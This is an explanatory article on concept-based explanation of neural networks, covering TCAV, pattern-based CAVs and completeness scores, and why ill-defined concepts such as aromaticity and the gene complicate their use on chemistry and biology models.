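# Concept-based explanation of scientific models when the concepts are ill-defined

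## What a concept is here, and why chemistry and biology lack a clean list

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a trained neural network relies on, in terms its users already reason with. A chemist might ask whether a toxicity model responds to aromatic rings, and a geneticist might ask whether a model of gene activity responds to the binding site of a particular protein. Each question is about a concept, which is a property of inputs that a person can use to describe them or reason about them. The standard methods require someone to name the concept first and then supply examples of it. For photographs, this is tedious but mostly straightforward, because people largely agree on what counts as a wheel or a stripe. It is harder in chemistry and biology, where several everyday concepts have rival definitions and no one considers the list of useful concepts complete.

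### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network turns an input into a prediction in stages called layers. The first layer takes the input, such as a stretch of DNA coded as numbers, and computes a new list of numbers from it. Each later layer computes its own list from the previous one, and the last layer gives the prediction. The list that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. If the list has 512 entries, each activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, which researchers call the layer's latent space.

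*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) splits a model f into two functions, f = g ∘ h. The function h maps an input x to its activation h(x), and g maps that activation to the prediction. Whatever the prediction depends on has to pass through h(x), so a single layer is a sensible place to look for concepts.

Training sets these numbers so that the predictions fit the data, regardless of whether a person could interpret them. One entry in the list (the output of one "neuron") may respond to several unrelated properties. Concept methods therefore work with directions, which are vectors in latent space that can mix many neurons, and assume that moving along a direction corresponds to having more of some property. Suppose a layer had only two neurons and the direction for "contains a ring" were (0.6, 0.8). A molecule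 with activation (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 along it, and a molecule at (−1, 0.5) would score −0.2. With a cutoff at zero, the method would classify the first molecule as containing a ring and the second as not containing one. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The assumption can fail for a given property in a given layer, so *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) allows for curved boundaries where no flat one separates the examples.

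### Which atom mattered, and which property

Input attribution, the more common kind of explanation, scores each part of the input for its effect on the prediction. The parts are pixels in a photograph, bases in a DNA sequence, or atoms in a molecule. *FACE* (2025) draws the usual contrast between input attribution, which marks pixels, and concept-based explanation, which might reveal that an animal classifier relies on "fur" or "ears".

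For scientific models, the gap is wider than that example suggests. Suppose the scores highlight a run of neighbouring bases in one DNA sequence. A geneticist may recognise it as the motif (a short recurring pattern) that binds CTCF, a protein that helps to fold chromosomes. But she has to make that identification herself, and repeat it for each sequence, before she can claim that the model responds to CTCF motifs in general. Some properties also don't belong to any single part of the input. Aromaticity in benzene, for example, is a property of the ring rather than of any one carbon atom. Concept-based explanation assigns importance to properties of this kind, which are not explicit in the raw data.

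Concept-based explanation comes in two forms. Concept attribution measures how much a concept chosen by the user influences the model's predictions, usually along a concept activation vector, the direction that separates the user's examples of the concept from a set of controls. In concept discovery, a program extracts candidate concepts from the model's activations without labelled examples. A person then inspects the inputs that score highest on each candidate and tries to work out what they share. Attribution misses any concept that the user didn't think to test, and discovery can return patterns that nobody can interpret.

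### The user's list

*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues, 2023) argues against relying on attribution alone, but it also identifies three problems with concepts that users supply. Users cannot feasibly cover every possible concept. In domains such as biology or chemistry, the concepts may be unclear or difficult to define. Users also ask only about what they already expect, which the paper calls experimenter bias, after a 1963 paper by Rosenthal and Fode. In that experiment, students who believed their rats were bright got better maze runs from them. The bias here is milder, because users' expectations shape which questions they ask but need not distort the answers. The 2023 paper concludes that concept vectors so far work only for concepts that are "well-identifiable and easy to label".

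Experimenter bias is hard to detect because every result can be correct. A user might test eight concepts, find that three matter, and report those three. If a ninth concept matters more than all of them, the eight scores won't show it. Graziani and colleagues give an example from image recognition. When they let a program find the concepts behind the class "police van", it found the police logo but also dog fur, which few people would have thought to list.

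Their experiments deal mainly with photographs, though, and the remark about biology and chemistry is a single sentence without an example. Mara Graziani repeats it in AIhub's *Exploring layers in deep learning models* (2023), also without an example, and hopes automatic discovery will reveal new patterns in both fields. The literature of chemistry and biology is the place to check whether the difficulty is as real as she supposes.

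### Four ways to be ill-defined

Kůr and colleagues define a concept as any function c that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent, 1 means present, and values in between express degree. The concept does not need a name. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* defines a concept more strictly, as an attribute whose meaning a human has defined. The looser definition is more useful here because we can sort the problems scientists have with concepts by what goes wrong with c.

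Sometimes c is easy to define but missing from the list because nobody has written it down. Solà (2017), in *Why Aromaticity Is a Suspicious Concept?*, gives an example, though not one about neural networks. Imidazoles and pyrazoles are families of five-membered rings, each with two nitrogen atoms, and imidazoles with a group attached to a nitrogen are more stable than the matching pyrazoles. The pyrazoles are less stable because their two nitrogens are joined by a weak bond, although a chemist might attribute the difference to aromaticity. Anyone who tested a model of stability only for aromaticity would miss the concept "contains a nitrogen–nitrogen bond".

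A concept is disputed when two or more functions share its name but give different values for some inputs. Aromaticity is the standard example in chemistry.

People may agree on c for a graded concept, but c can take any value from 0 to 1, so a method that needs examples and non-examples also needs a threshold. Binding motifs are graded in this way. CTCF preferentially binds sequences with certain bases at certain positions, and real sites match this pattern to varying degrees, so "contains a CTCF motif" is true or false only once someone has picked a threshold.

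The last kind of concept is a pattern that has no name yet, though a person can perhaps see it. The user study instructions in *FaCT* (2025) warn participants about this case by showing a set of images that clearly belong together, although a word for what unites them may be hard to find. People can at least confirm a pattern in photographs by looking at them, but nobody can grasp a thousand bases of DNA that immediately.

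The kinds overlap. Aromaticity is both disputed and graded, and it is worth following in detail because chemists have argued about it so openly.

### Aromaticity

Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms. It can be drawn with alternating single and double bonds in two equally good ways, but in the molecule the electrons responsible for the double bonds (the π electrons) are spread around the whole ring. This makes the ring unusually stable, a condition chemists call aromaticity in benzene and its many relatives. Merino, Solà and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that about two-thirds of known molecules are aromatic or have aromatic rings. They asked theoretical and experimental specialists about the concept, and the specialists disagreed on nearly everything, including whether the official definition needs changing. The specialists discussed four main criteria for aromaticity.

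The energetic criterion goes back to the original observation that an aromatic ring is more stable than it would be if its electrons did not spread around the ring. The accepted figure for benzene is about 30 kilocalories per mole, but no benzene without this spreading exists to compare with, so the figure shifts with the reference molecules a chemist chooses. Other effects are similar in size. Judy Wu, one of the specialists, points out that the ring compresses its carbon–carbon single bonds from their ideal 1.54 ångströms to 1.40, which raises its energy by about 30 kilocalories per mole and roughly offsets the stabilisation from aromaticity.

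The structural sign of aromaticity is that bond lengths around the ring even out, which X-ray crystallography can measure. This sign is weak because some non-aromatic molecules are more symmetrical than some aromatic ones, as Pütz (2013) notes in *Graph kernel based aromaticity prediction*, a bachelor's thesis from Freiburg.

The magnetic criterion has the advantage of needing no reference molecule. In a magnetic field, the electrons of an aromatic ring circulate, producing a ring current whose effects appear in nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. Jishan Wu prefers magnetic and structural criteria because he can measure them. Cina Foroutan-Nejad objects that many chemists treat a ring current as if it were electron delocalisation, although the current is a response to an external field and delocalisation is a property of the undisturbed molecule. Dage Sundholm does not accept the distinction,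 since other accepted properties of undisturbed molecules, such as polarisability, are also responses to a field. The criterion is hard to apply to molecules with very heavy metals and to excited states.

Reactivity is the oldest criterion for aromaticity. Benzene tends to swap one attached atom for another and keep its ring, whereas an ordinary double bond would open and add atoms. But strain, oxidation state and many other factors also affect how a molecule reacts, so Harry Anderson regards this criterion as obsolete. In his view, wherever it indicates aromaticity, one of the other three criteria does so more reliably.

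The criteria disagree because each measures a consequence of aromaticity that also has other causes. The numerical indices add to the disagreement. Solà lists thirty of them, calls the list incomplete, and reports that they do not all rank a series of molecules in the same order.

Chemists explain disagreements between aromaticity indices in two ways. Some hold that aromaticity is multidimensional, so one molecule can be more aromatic than another magnetically but less aromatic energetically. Solà rejects this view, arguing that with enough dimensions one can justify any ranking, and that many of the contradictions are failures of particular indices. If the multidimensional view is right, "aromatic" names several concepts, and users of concept methods should test a network for each one separately. On Solà's view, there is one concept with noisy labels, and better labels would help.

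The proposed remedies also conflict. Foroutan-Nejad would call a molecule aromatic only if it meets every criterion, which would exclude many controversial metal compounds. Anderson would often ask instead whether the molecule shows an aromatic ring current. He and Sundholm add that aromaticity comes in degrees, given by the strength of the current. Gernot Frenking would leave the official definition alone because he thinks attempts to sharpen it have created more confusion than clarity.

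### What the software does

Chemists can leave open the question of what counts as aromatic, but software that handles molecules needs a definition because it routinely labels atoms and bonds "aromatic". The documentation of RDKit, a widely used open-source toolkit, says that because chemists cannot agree, "it's necessary to pick something arbitrary and stick to it".

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, with capital letters for ordinary atoms and lowercase letters for aromatic ones. Depth-First's *The Trouble with Hückel* traces the aromatic label to the two ways of drawing a benzene ring. Without the label, a single substance such as ortho-fluorophenol would have two spellings, which would complicate a database. Daylight, the company behind the original software, warned users that the label was only for representing chemical information and implied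 nothing about reactivity or magnetic spectra, but many chemists use it as if it did. In a small informal poll by Depth-First, half of the respondents used the label to convey something that the plain structure does not.

The programs mostly start from Hückel's rule, under which a flat single ring is aromatic if it holds 4n + 2 π electrons, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rule is incomplete as an instruction to a computer. It doesn't cover fused rings, which are common in chemistry. It requires the ring to be flat, but SMILES contains no coordinates. It also doesn't specify how many electrons to count for a ring atom with a double bond pointing out of the ring. Each group of developers filled these gaps in its own way. Mayfield writes in *Class Aromaticity*, part of the Chemistry Development Kit (CDK) documentation, that the results normally differ because the models differ in which atoms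 they allow and how many electrons each contributes, and because the programs test different rings. He adds that the models are often "ill-defined or unpublished".

A small difference in rules can make programs disagree about whether a molecule such as 2-pyridone is aromatic. This molecule is a six-membered ring of five carbons and one nitrogen, with an oxygen double-bonded to the carbon next to the nitrogen. RDKit counts two electrons for the nitrogen, one for each of four carbons, and none for the carbon that carries the oxygen. That makes six, which is 4n + 2 with n = 1, so the ring is aromatic. The message that Greg L. (2018) answers in *Aromaticity question*, on the RDKit mailing list, confirms that pyridone comes out aromatic there. The older detector in CDK, since retired, did not allow an aromatic ring atom to have a double bond pointing outwards, so it did not classify 2-pyridone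 as aromatic. The two programs differ only in whether they count that carbon as contributing zero electrons or exclude it from aromatic rings. According to a table in Sayle (2012), in *cheminformatics toolkits*, Daylight, RDKit, ChemAxon and Open Babel counted zero for such an atom, while CDK and Indigo did not allow it. ChemAxon's *Differences between the basic and general methods* gives 2-pyridone as a case that its general method tries to accommodate and its basic method does not.

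A note on harder cases in RDKit's source file *Aromaticity.cpp* includes a copper complex in which RDKit finds two aromatic rings and Daylight finds none. When a nitrogen replaces one charged oxygen, Daylight also finds two.

OpenEye's *Aromaticity Perception* gives the clearest side-by-side comparison, because OpenEye's commercial toolkit can imitate five sets of aromaticity rules. Its example molecule has three rings: a pyrimidine (four carbons, two nitrogens), a furan (four carbons, one oxygen) and a pyridone. The labels from each set of rules are as follows.

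| Ring | OpenEye | Daylight | MMFF | Tripos | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidine | aromatic | aromatic | aromatic | aromatic | aromatic |
| Furan | aromatic | aromatic | aromatic | not | not |
| Pyridone | aromatic | aromatic | not | not | not |

Furan is not aromatic under the Tripos and MDL rules because its oxygen would have to contribute two electrons, which those rules do not allow. Some details of the rules are also uncertain. RDKit's developers found no public description of the MDL model, so they rebuilt it from OpenEye's documentation. They list azulene, a five-membered ring fused to a seven-membered one, as a molecule that can be aromatic under the model. But Sayle, who had worked at both Daylight and OpenEye, told an audience of RDKit users that azulene is not aromatic under MDL's model.

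These differences affect later calculations. Sayle estimated how furan divides between oil and water with a formula that adds up a contribution for each type of atom. He got 0.651 with the furan atoms labelled non-aromatic and 1.357 with them labelled aromatic, against a measured 1.34. In *ErtlFunctionalGroupsFinder*, a program that breaks molecules into functional groups, changing the electron-counting rule turns three groups in one molecule into a single larger one. The effect on networks that read SMILES is even more direct. The furan in OpenEye's example is written in lowercase under one set of rules and in capitals under another, so the network's input depends on whether the toolkit labels the atoms aromatic. If such a network appears to have a direction for "aromatic", it may have learned some chemistry or only how to tell lowercase from capitals. According to Open Babel's *Handling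 of aromaticity*, the toolkit by default discards the aromatic labels it reads and assigns its own when it writes a molecule out, because strings from different sources may follow different models.

### What counts as a gene

The concept of a gene has a similar history in biology. When Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, it meant a unit of inheritance, whatever that was made of. In the 1940s George Beadle and Edward Tatum linked each gene to one enzyme. Seymour Benzer's work in the 1950s supplied a test for whether two mutations lie in the same gene. A researcher puts two mutations that each disable the same function into one cell, on separate copies of the DNA. If the function returns, the mutations lie in different genes. Molecular biologists later came to think of a gene as a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA and, usually, translates into protein.

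For many genes these ideas pick out the same stretch of DNA, but for some they don't. Limb development depends on a gene called SHH, and one of the switches that turn it on lies about a million bases away, inside a different gene, LMBR1. A mutation in the switch can give a child extra fingers, and the child can pass the mutation on. The switch is part of SHH if we define genes by inheritance, but part of LMBR1 if we define them by what the cell copies into RNA. The human locus CDKN2A yields two unrelated proteins, which the cell makes partly from the same DNA, read in different frames (that is, with the three-letter "words" starting at different bases). The locus holds two genes if we count by protein and one if we count by shared DNA, and the official nomenclature lists it as one.

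*What Is a Gene, Post-ENCODE?* (Gerstein et al., 2007) proposed a revised definition of the gene after the pilot phase of ENCODE, a project to map the working parts of the human genome. It defines a gene as a union of genomic sequences that encode a coherent set of functional products, which may overlap. This excludes the distant stretches of DNA that switch genes on or off. The definition is serviceable, but biologists can still disagree about what counts as "coherent" or "functional".

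As in chemistry, the disagreement extends to the databases. Abascal and colleagues (2018), in *Loose Ends*, compared the three main reference catalogues of human protein-coding genes. Of the 22,210 genes listed as coding in at least one catalogue, the catalogues differed on 2,764, or one in eight. Most of the disputed genes showed no trace of the natural selection that preserves working proteins, so Abascal and colleagues judged them unlikely to code for functional proteins. The catalogues have changed since then, but anyone testing a genome model for "lies in a protein-coding gene" still has to use examples that depend on the choice of catalogue.

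Evidence can settle much of the dispute over the gene count, because biologists can check whether a locus makes a working protein. But no experiment will decide whether the carbon in 2-pyridone contributes zero electrons or fails to qualify.

### Whether vagueness matters

Many chemists would find this less alarming than it sounds. Solà says that listeners at his lectures often complain that aromaticity is not well defined, and that he usually answers that the most fruitful concepts in chemistry have the same problem. One complaint came from a speaker who had explained his own results the day before by hyperconjugation, a related kind of electron sharing that also has no strict physical definition. Merino and colleagues add atomic charge, acidity and the chemical bond itself to the list, and cite an older warning from Gerhard Binsch against insisting too much on rigour. Solà concludes that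 the lack of a strict definition is not reason enough to question aromaticity, which helps chemists understand structure, spectra and reactivity. Paolo Lazzeretti, however, reports that a few sceptics think chemistry could drop the concept without loss unless someone ties it to something measurable.

Solà seems right about chemists. They judge each case, and a vague word does little harm to someone who knows when not to rely on it. A concept attribution program lacks that judgement and has only the examples someone gave it, so Solà's practical advice may be more useful here than his defence. He recommends using several indices that rest on different physical properties, placing most confidence in cases where they all agree and drawing weaker conclusions, if any, where they conflict. The criteria usually agree for benzene and its close relatives, so a user can label those molecules without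 much worry. For pyridones and copper complexes, however, the answer about the network will depend partly on whose rule was used to choose the examples.

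## Concept attribution from user-supplied examples

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) lets users specify a concept with examples instead of a written definition. To test whether a toxicity model relies on aromatic rings, a chemist supplies some molecules she considers aromatic and some controls, and a program measures how the model's output responds to whatever separates the two sets. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. Later researchers kept the basic procedure but changed the significance test. Some also compute the concept's direction differently, because the original calculation can give a misleading answer.

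### From examples to a score

The procedure uses a trained network without changing it. The user picks one layer, runs the concept examples and the controls through the network, and records the activations at that layer. A linear classifier is then fitted to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

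If the classifier also sorts new examples correctly, the layer carries information about the concept. But that information may not affect the network's output. *ICON decomposition* (2026) explains that CAV methods were meant to test whether it does. To do this, TCAV needs the part of the network after the chosen layer.

As before, let h(x) be the activation for an input x. Let g map that activation to the network's raw score for one class, such as "toxic", and let v be the CAV. The sensitivity of the class to the concept at x is the directional derivative

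S(x) = lim(ε→0) [g(h(x) + εv) − g(h(x))] / ε = ∇g(h(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the class score rises when the activation moves slightly in the direction of the CAV. The gradient ∇g gives the rate for each entry of the activation separately, and its dot product with v combines them. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

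In the earlier example, the layer has two neurons and the direction for "contains a ring" is (0.6, 0.8). We now assume that the class "toxic" has four molecules.

| Molecule | Gradient | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| B | (0, −1) | 0.6 × 0 − 0.8 × 1 | −0.8 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 | 1.4 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |

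Two of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. All four predictions respond to the direction, two upwards and two downwards, so this score does not mean that the model ignores rings. The score ignores the size of each derivative, so C counts no more than A. Kim and colleagues mention that the magnitudes could be used instead, and the mean derivative here is 0.25.

Counting signs also makes the score sensitive to small changes in the CAV. If a new set of controls turned the CAV by 13 degrees, to about (0.40, 0.92), the derivative for D would change from −0.2 to about 0.06 and the score would jump to 0.75. The CAV becomes more stable with more random controls, but *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that the score need not stabilize at the same rate.

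### Comparison with random examples

Any two sets of inputs yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random controls each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold (a Bonferroni correction) to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" scored high for the class "zebra", and the test correctly filtered out those CAVs.

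Later users mostly compare the concept with random CAVs rather than with a fixed 0.5. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, train 30 CAVs for each concept, all with the same concept examples but different random controls. They train further CAVs to separate one random set from another, and call the mean score of these the null. It is often close to 0.5. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, then compares the means:

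t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores for the concept CAVs and the random CAVs, s₁² and s₀² are the variances, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of runs. Nicolson and colleagues count a concept as meaningful if p is below 0.01. Because the formula includes the number of runs, a trivial difference can become significant if the user trains enough CAVs. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) sensibly addresses this by also reporting the effect size, which is the mean score minus the null mean. It uses 20 runs and corrects for testing seven concepts at once.

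The number of controls a user needs depends on the setup. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) finds that a modest number, spread over several independent runs, is enough for stable scores, but advises users to recalibrate when they change the network, layer or implementation.

A significant result shows only that the model's output responds more consistently to the direction derived from these examples than to random directions. If every aromatic molecule in the set is also large, and the model responds to size, aromaticity will pass the test. Training 500 CAVs on the same molecules won't expose the problem. The melanoma audit draws new concept images as well as new controls for each run, which is a better check on the choice of examples, although the images still come from one labelled pool.

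### The examples become the definition

TCAV doesn't need many examples. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that "arms" mattered more to a network's classification of dumbbells than the other concepts they tested, presumably because the training photographs showed people lifting dumbbells. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and the network doesn't need retraining. This makes TCAV attractive to scientists whose concepts have no agreed definition.

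However, the program never uses the concept's name, so a CAV represents whatever its examples have in common. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on photographs labelled "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties in the photographs. Similarly, RDKit and CDK's old detector classify 2-pyridone differently, so two chemists who label examples of "aromatic" with different programs can get different CAVs under the same name, with no warning from either program.

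The 'concept' that the boundary captures depends on the controls as well as the examples. If the controls are random molecules, the boundary may reflect any property that is more common in aromatic molecules than in others, including flatness and a high share of carbon. Fewer of these differences remain if the controls are non-aromatic rings of similar size. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' relative CAV uses examples of a rival concept as controls, such as black hair for brown hair, or dots and meshes for stripes. The result then describes what distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes, not stripes in general.

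Concept vectors also rest on two assumptions about the network, which Walker (2024) lists in *Concept Boundary Vectors*. A flat boundary must separate the activations of different concepts, and the activations for one concept must be similar enough for a single vector to capture most of its meaning. Researchers discuss the first assumption more often. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), for example, treats linear concepts as a first-order approximation and acknowledges recent work that questions them. In chemistry, the second assumption seems at least as doubtful. If aromaticity is really several properties under one name, a single vector will average over them.

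A user also has to choose the layer. Kim and colleagues found that a linear classifier could recognise colours throughout an image network, while objects and people became easier to recognise in later layers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that the right choice depends on the concept and the architecture. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that TCAV is highly sensitive to the quality, quantity and diversity of the examples, and that it is still used mainly in research.

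### Tests where the answer is known

Researchers normally don't know which concepts a network relies on, so they build test cases in which they do. Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written across them. For one network the caption always named the right class, and for the others random words replaced it at different rates. To find out which cue each network used, they removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while for cucumbers the balance between picture and caption varied. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which mark important pixels, for two of the networks. Using the maps, participants identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected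 from guessing.

That is good evidence for TCAV where the concepts are easy to tell apart. Nicolson and colleagues looked for harder cases with Elements, a set of computer-generated images, each containing four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles". A small network reached 99.98% accuracy on held-out images, which it could hardly do without using the right properties. Nicolson and colleagues ran similar tests on ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on the ImageNet photographs.

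Nicolson and colleagues first ask whether a concept has the same effect from one layer to the next. Let f map activations a in one layer to activations in a later one. CAVs v₁ and v₂ in the two layers are consistent if f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input. They prove that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a periodic one that repeats at intervals of v₁. Real layers are very unlikely to have this form. Many set negative numbers to zero, so adding 1 to a neuron affects the next layer if the neuron is at 2 but not if it is at −3.

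Exact consistency is a strict standard, and a user could do without it if the scores from different layers agreed on whether a concept's influence is positive or negative. They usually do, but not always. In Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. To measure agreement, Nicolson and colleagues took the share q of layers whose score lies above the null and computed |2(q − 0.5)|, which is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ImageNet, where they tested 16 concepts on six classes. But 23% of the Elements values and 14% of the ImageNet values were 0.5 or lower, which with four layers would mean that at least one disagrees with the rest. A user who tests only one layer cannot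 tell whether other layers would disagree.

They next studied entanglement, where the CAV for one concept also represents another. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, all combinations of colour and shape were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third it was close to the similarity of a concept with itself. Mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarity, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

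Entanglement changed the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the balanced version, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles and so was unlikely to be using colour. I would not rule colour out on that evidence, because anything red in this version is a triangle, so a network could use red as evidence of a triangle without making mistakes.

 

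The problem extends beyond CAVs. *ICON decomposition* notes that any linear classifier trained to detect a concept also learns whatever correlates with it. Such correlations are common in scientific data. In SMILES strings, aromatic atoms and lowercase letters co-occur as strictly as red and triangles do in the last version of Elements, so no choice of ordinary examples can separate them.

The remaining test concerned position. When a concept appeared only on the left of the example images, the CAV had most of its weight in the left part of the layer. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the right often did not differ from the null. These position-bound CAVs were useful here because they showed that the network treats the two sides differently, but they would mislead a user who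 had collected left-hand examples by accident and labelled the result "striped". A set of DNA sequences with the motif always in the centre could cause the same problem.

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Dermatologists had labelled twelve clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, in a separate set of images. With random images as controls, the classifiers for these concepts were only 50–65% accurate (guessing would give 50%). When the controls were images that the dermatologists had marked as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings then often had the most similar CAVs. For instance, "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared their controls.

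Little in the TCAV scores suggested a problem. Many scores were consistent across layers, and the irregular and atypical concepts scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores, which is worrying because it shows that judging an explanation by whether it looks right can mislead.

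Nicolson and colleagues advise computing CAVs at several layers, checking that related concepts are as similar as expected, and plotting how a CAV's weight is distributed across the image. They also remind users that a high score may come from an entangled concept. These checks detect problems but do not solve them. For example, "contains a ruler" had a positive influence at one layer of the melanoma network and a negative influence at another. The classifier accuracies at the two layers were less than a percentage point apart, and Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion.

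### Why the boundary can point the wrong way

Even with good examples, the CAV can point in a different direction from the concept, because a classifier is trained to separate two sets, not to describe how they differ. Suppose a layer has two neurons that both respond to the size of a molecule, and a ring adds 1 to the first neuron only. Four controls of increasing size have activations (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The same molecules with a ring have activations (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3).

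The effect of the ring is (1, 0). But the first neuron alone cannot separate the two sets, since a value of 2 could mean a large molecule without a ring or a smaller one with a ring. Subtracting the second neuron from the first removes the effect of size and separates the sets perfectly. A classifier that looks for the widest gap between the sets therefore gives the CAV (0.71, −0.71), which includes the second neuron only to cancel size. This CAV is 45 degrees away from the ring's effect.

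This can reverse the sign of the result. If the output's gradient is (1, 2), adding a ring raises the output at a rate of 1, but the derivative along the classifier's CAV is 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71. The molecule then counts as evidence that rings lower the output.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, propose a remedy that comes from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues had described the problem in 2014. A classifier predicts the label from the activation. Pahde and colleagues instead predict the activation from the label, one neuron at a time, and call the result a pattern-based CAV. When each example either has the concept or lacks it, the calculation reduces to a difference of means:

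v = (mean activation of the concept examples) − (mean activation of the controls)

In the example, the means are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so v = (1, 0), as it should be.

To test this on real networks, they made pairs of images with and without a concept, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions. They treated the change in activation within each pair as the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to it than the classifier's CAVs at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, on each of three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours pattern-based CAVs because the true direction is itself a difference of activations, but that difference is also the effect of adding the concept on the layer.

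A test with cartoon birds does not depend on that choice. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular beak, and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be as far as possible from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs reached this maximum distance but the classifier's CAVs did not. In ResNet18 every type of CAV reached it, so the type of CAV does not always matter.

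Pattern-based CAVs were also less affected when Pahde and colleagues mislabelled some of the examples. That is encouraging for concepts with randomly noisy labels, but disputes over aromaticity are systematic. If two programs label pyridones differently, they do so every time, which shifts the mean. Pahde and colleagues still recommend the classifier for deciding whether a concept is present in a given input, because it separates the two sets better.

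A difference of means removes the influence of size only if size is balanced between the sets. If the molecules with rings are also larger on average, the CAV will encode size as well. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work, but the obvious solution is to change only the concept, as they did with the timestamps. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* explains models with such interventions, using photographs of faces as its example, but its method needs a causal model of the concepts and a way to generate an input from them. A chemist can often make matched pairs for "contains a ring", but not for the aromaticity of benzene, because there is no benzene without delocalised electrons.

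## When the list is incomplete or the concept has no sharp boundary

Matched pairs and pattern-based CAVs improve the direction for a concept that the user has already chosen. They cannot reveal a concept missing from the user's list, and they still need examples sorted into two sets. Attribution can still be informative when the list is incomplete or the examples are hard to sort, but the two problems need different methods.

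### How much a list leaves out

A user who has tested eight concepts can ask how well those eight would predict by themselves. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turn that question into a completeness score. They first replace each activation with its dot products with the concept vectors, so that eight concepts leave eight numbers. Dot products below a threshold count as zero, because a low value means only that the input is not close to the concept. A small added network then learns to rebuild an activation from these numbers, and the remaining layers of the original model make a prediction from it. The score compares the accuracy of these predictions with the model's usual accuracy:

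completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full model − chance accuracy)

Suppose a toxicity model is right for 90% of molecules, guessing would be right for 50%, and predictions from the eight concepts alone are right for 82%. The completeness is (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.8. The user knows that the list leaves something out, but not what is missing. The shortfall could come from one important concept, such as the nitrogen–nitrogen bond in pyrazoles, or from a dozen minor ones.

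Scores can be high with very few concepts. Four directions that a program extracted scored 0.97 for a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. If guessing is right half the time, that score means the four directions alone gave about 89% accuracy.

The completeness score can be 0 even when the user has found all but one of the relevant concepts, so it does not measure the share of them found. Yeh and colleagues show this with a model whose output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. Anyone who knows all the concepts but one can still only guess the output, so the completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. TCAV may miss every concept in such a model, because each one raises the output for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other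 half.

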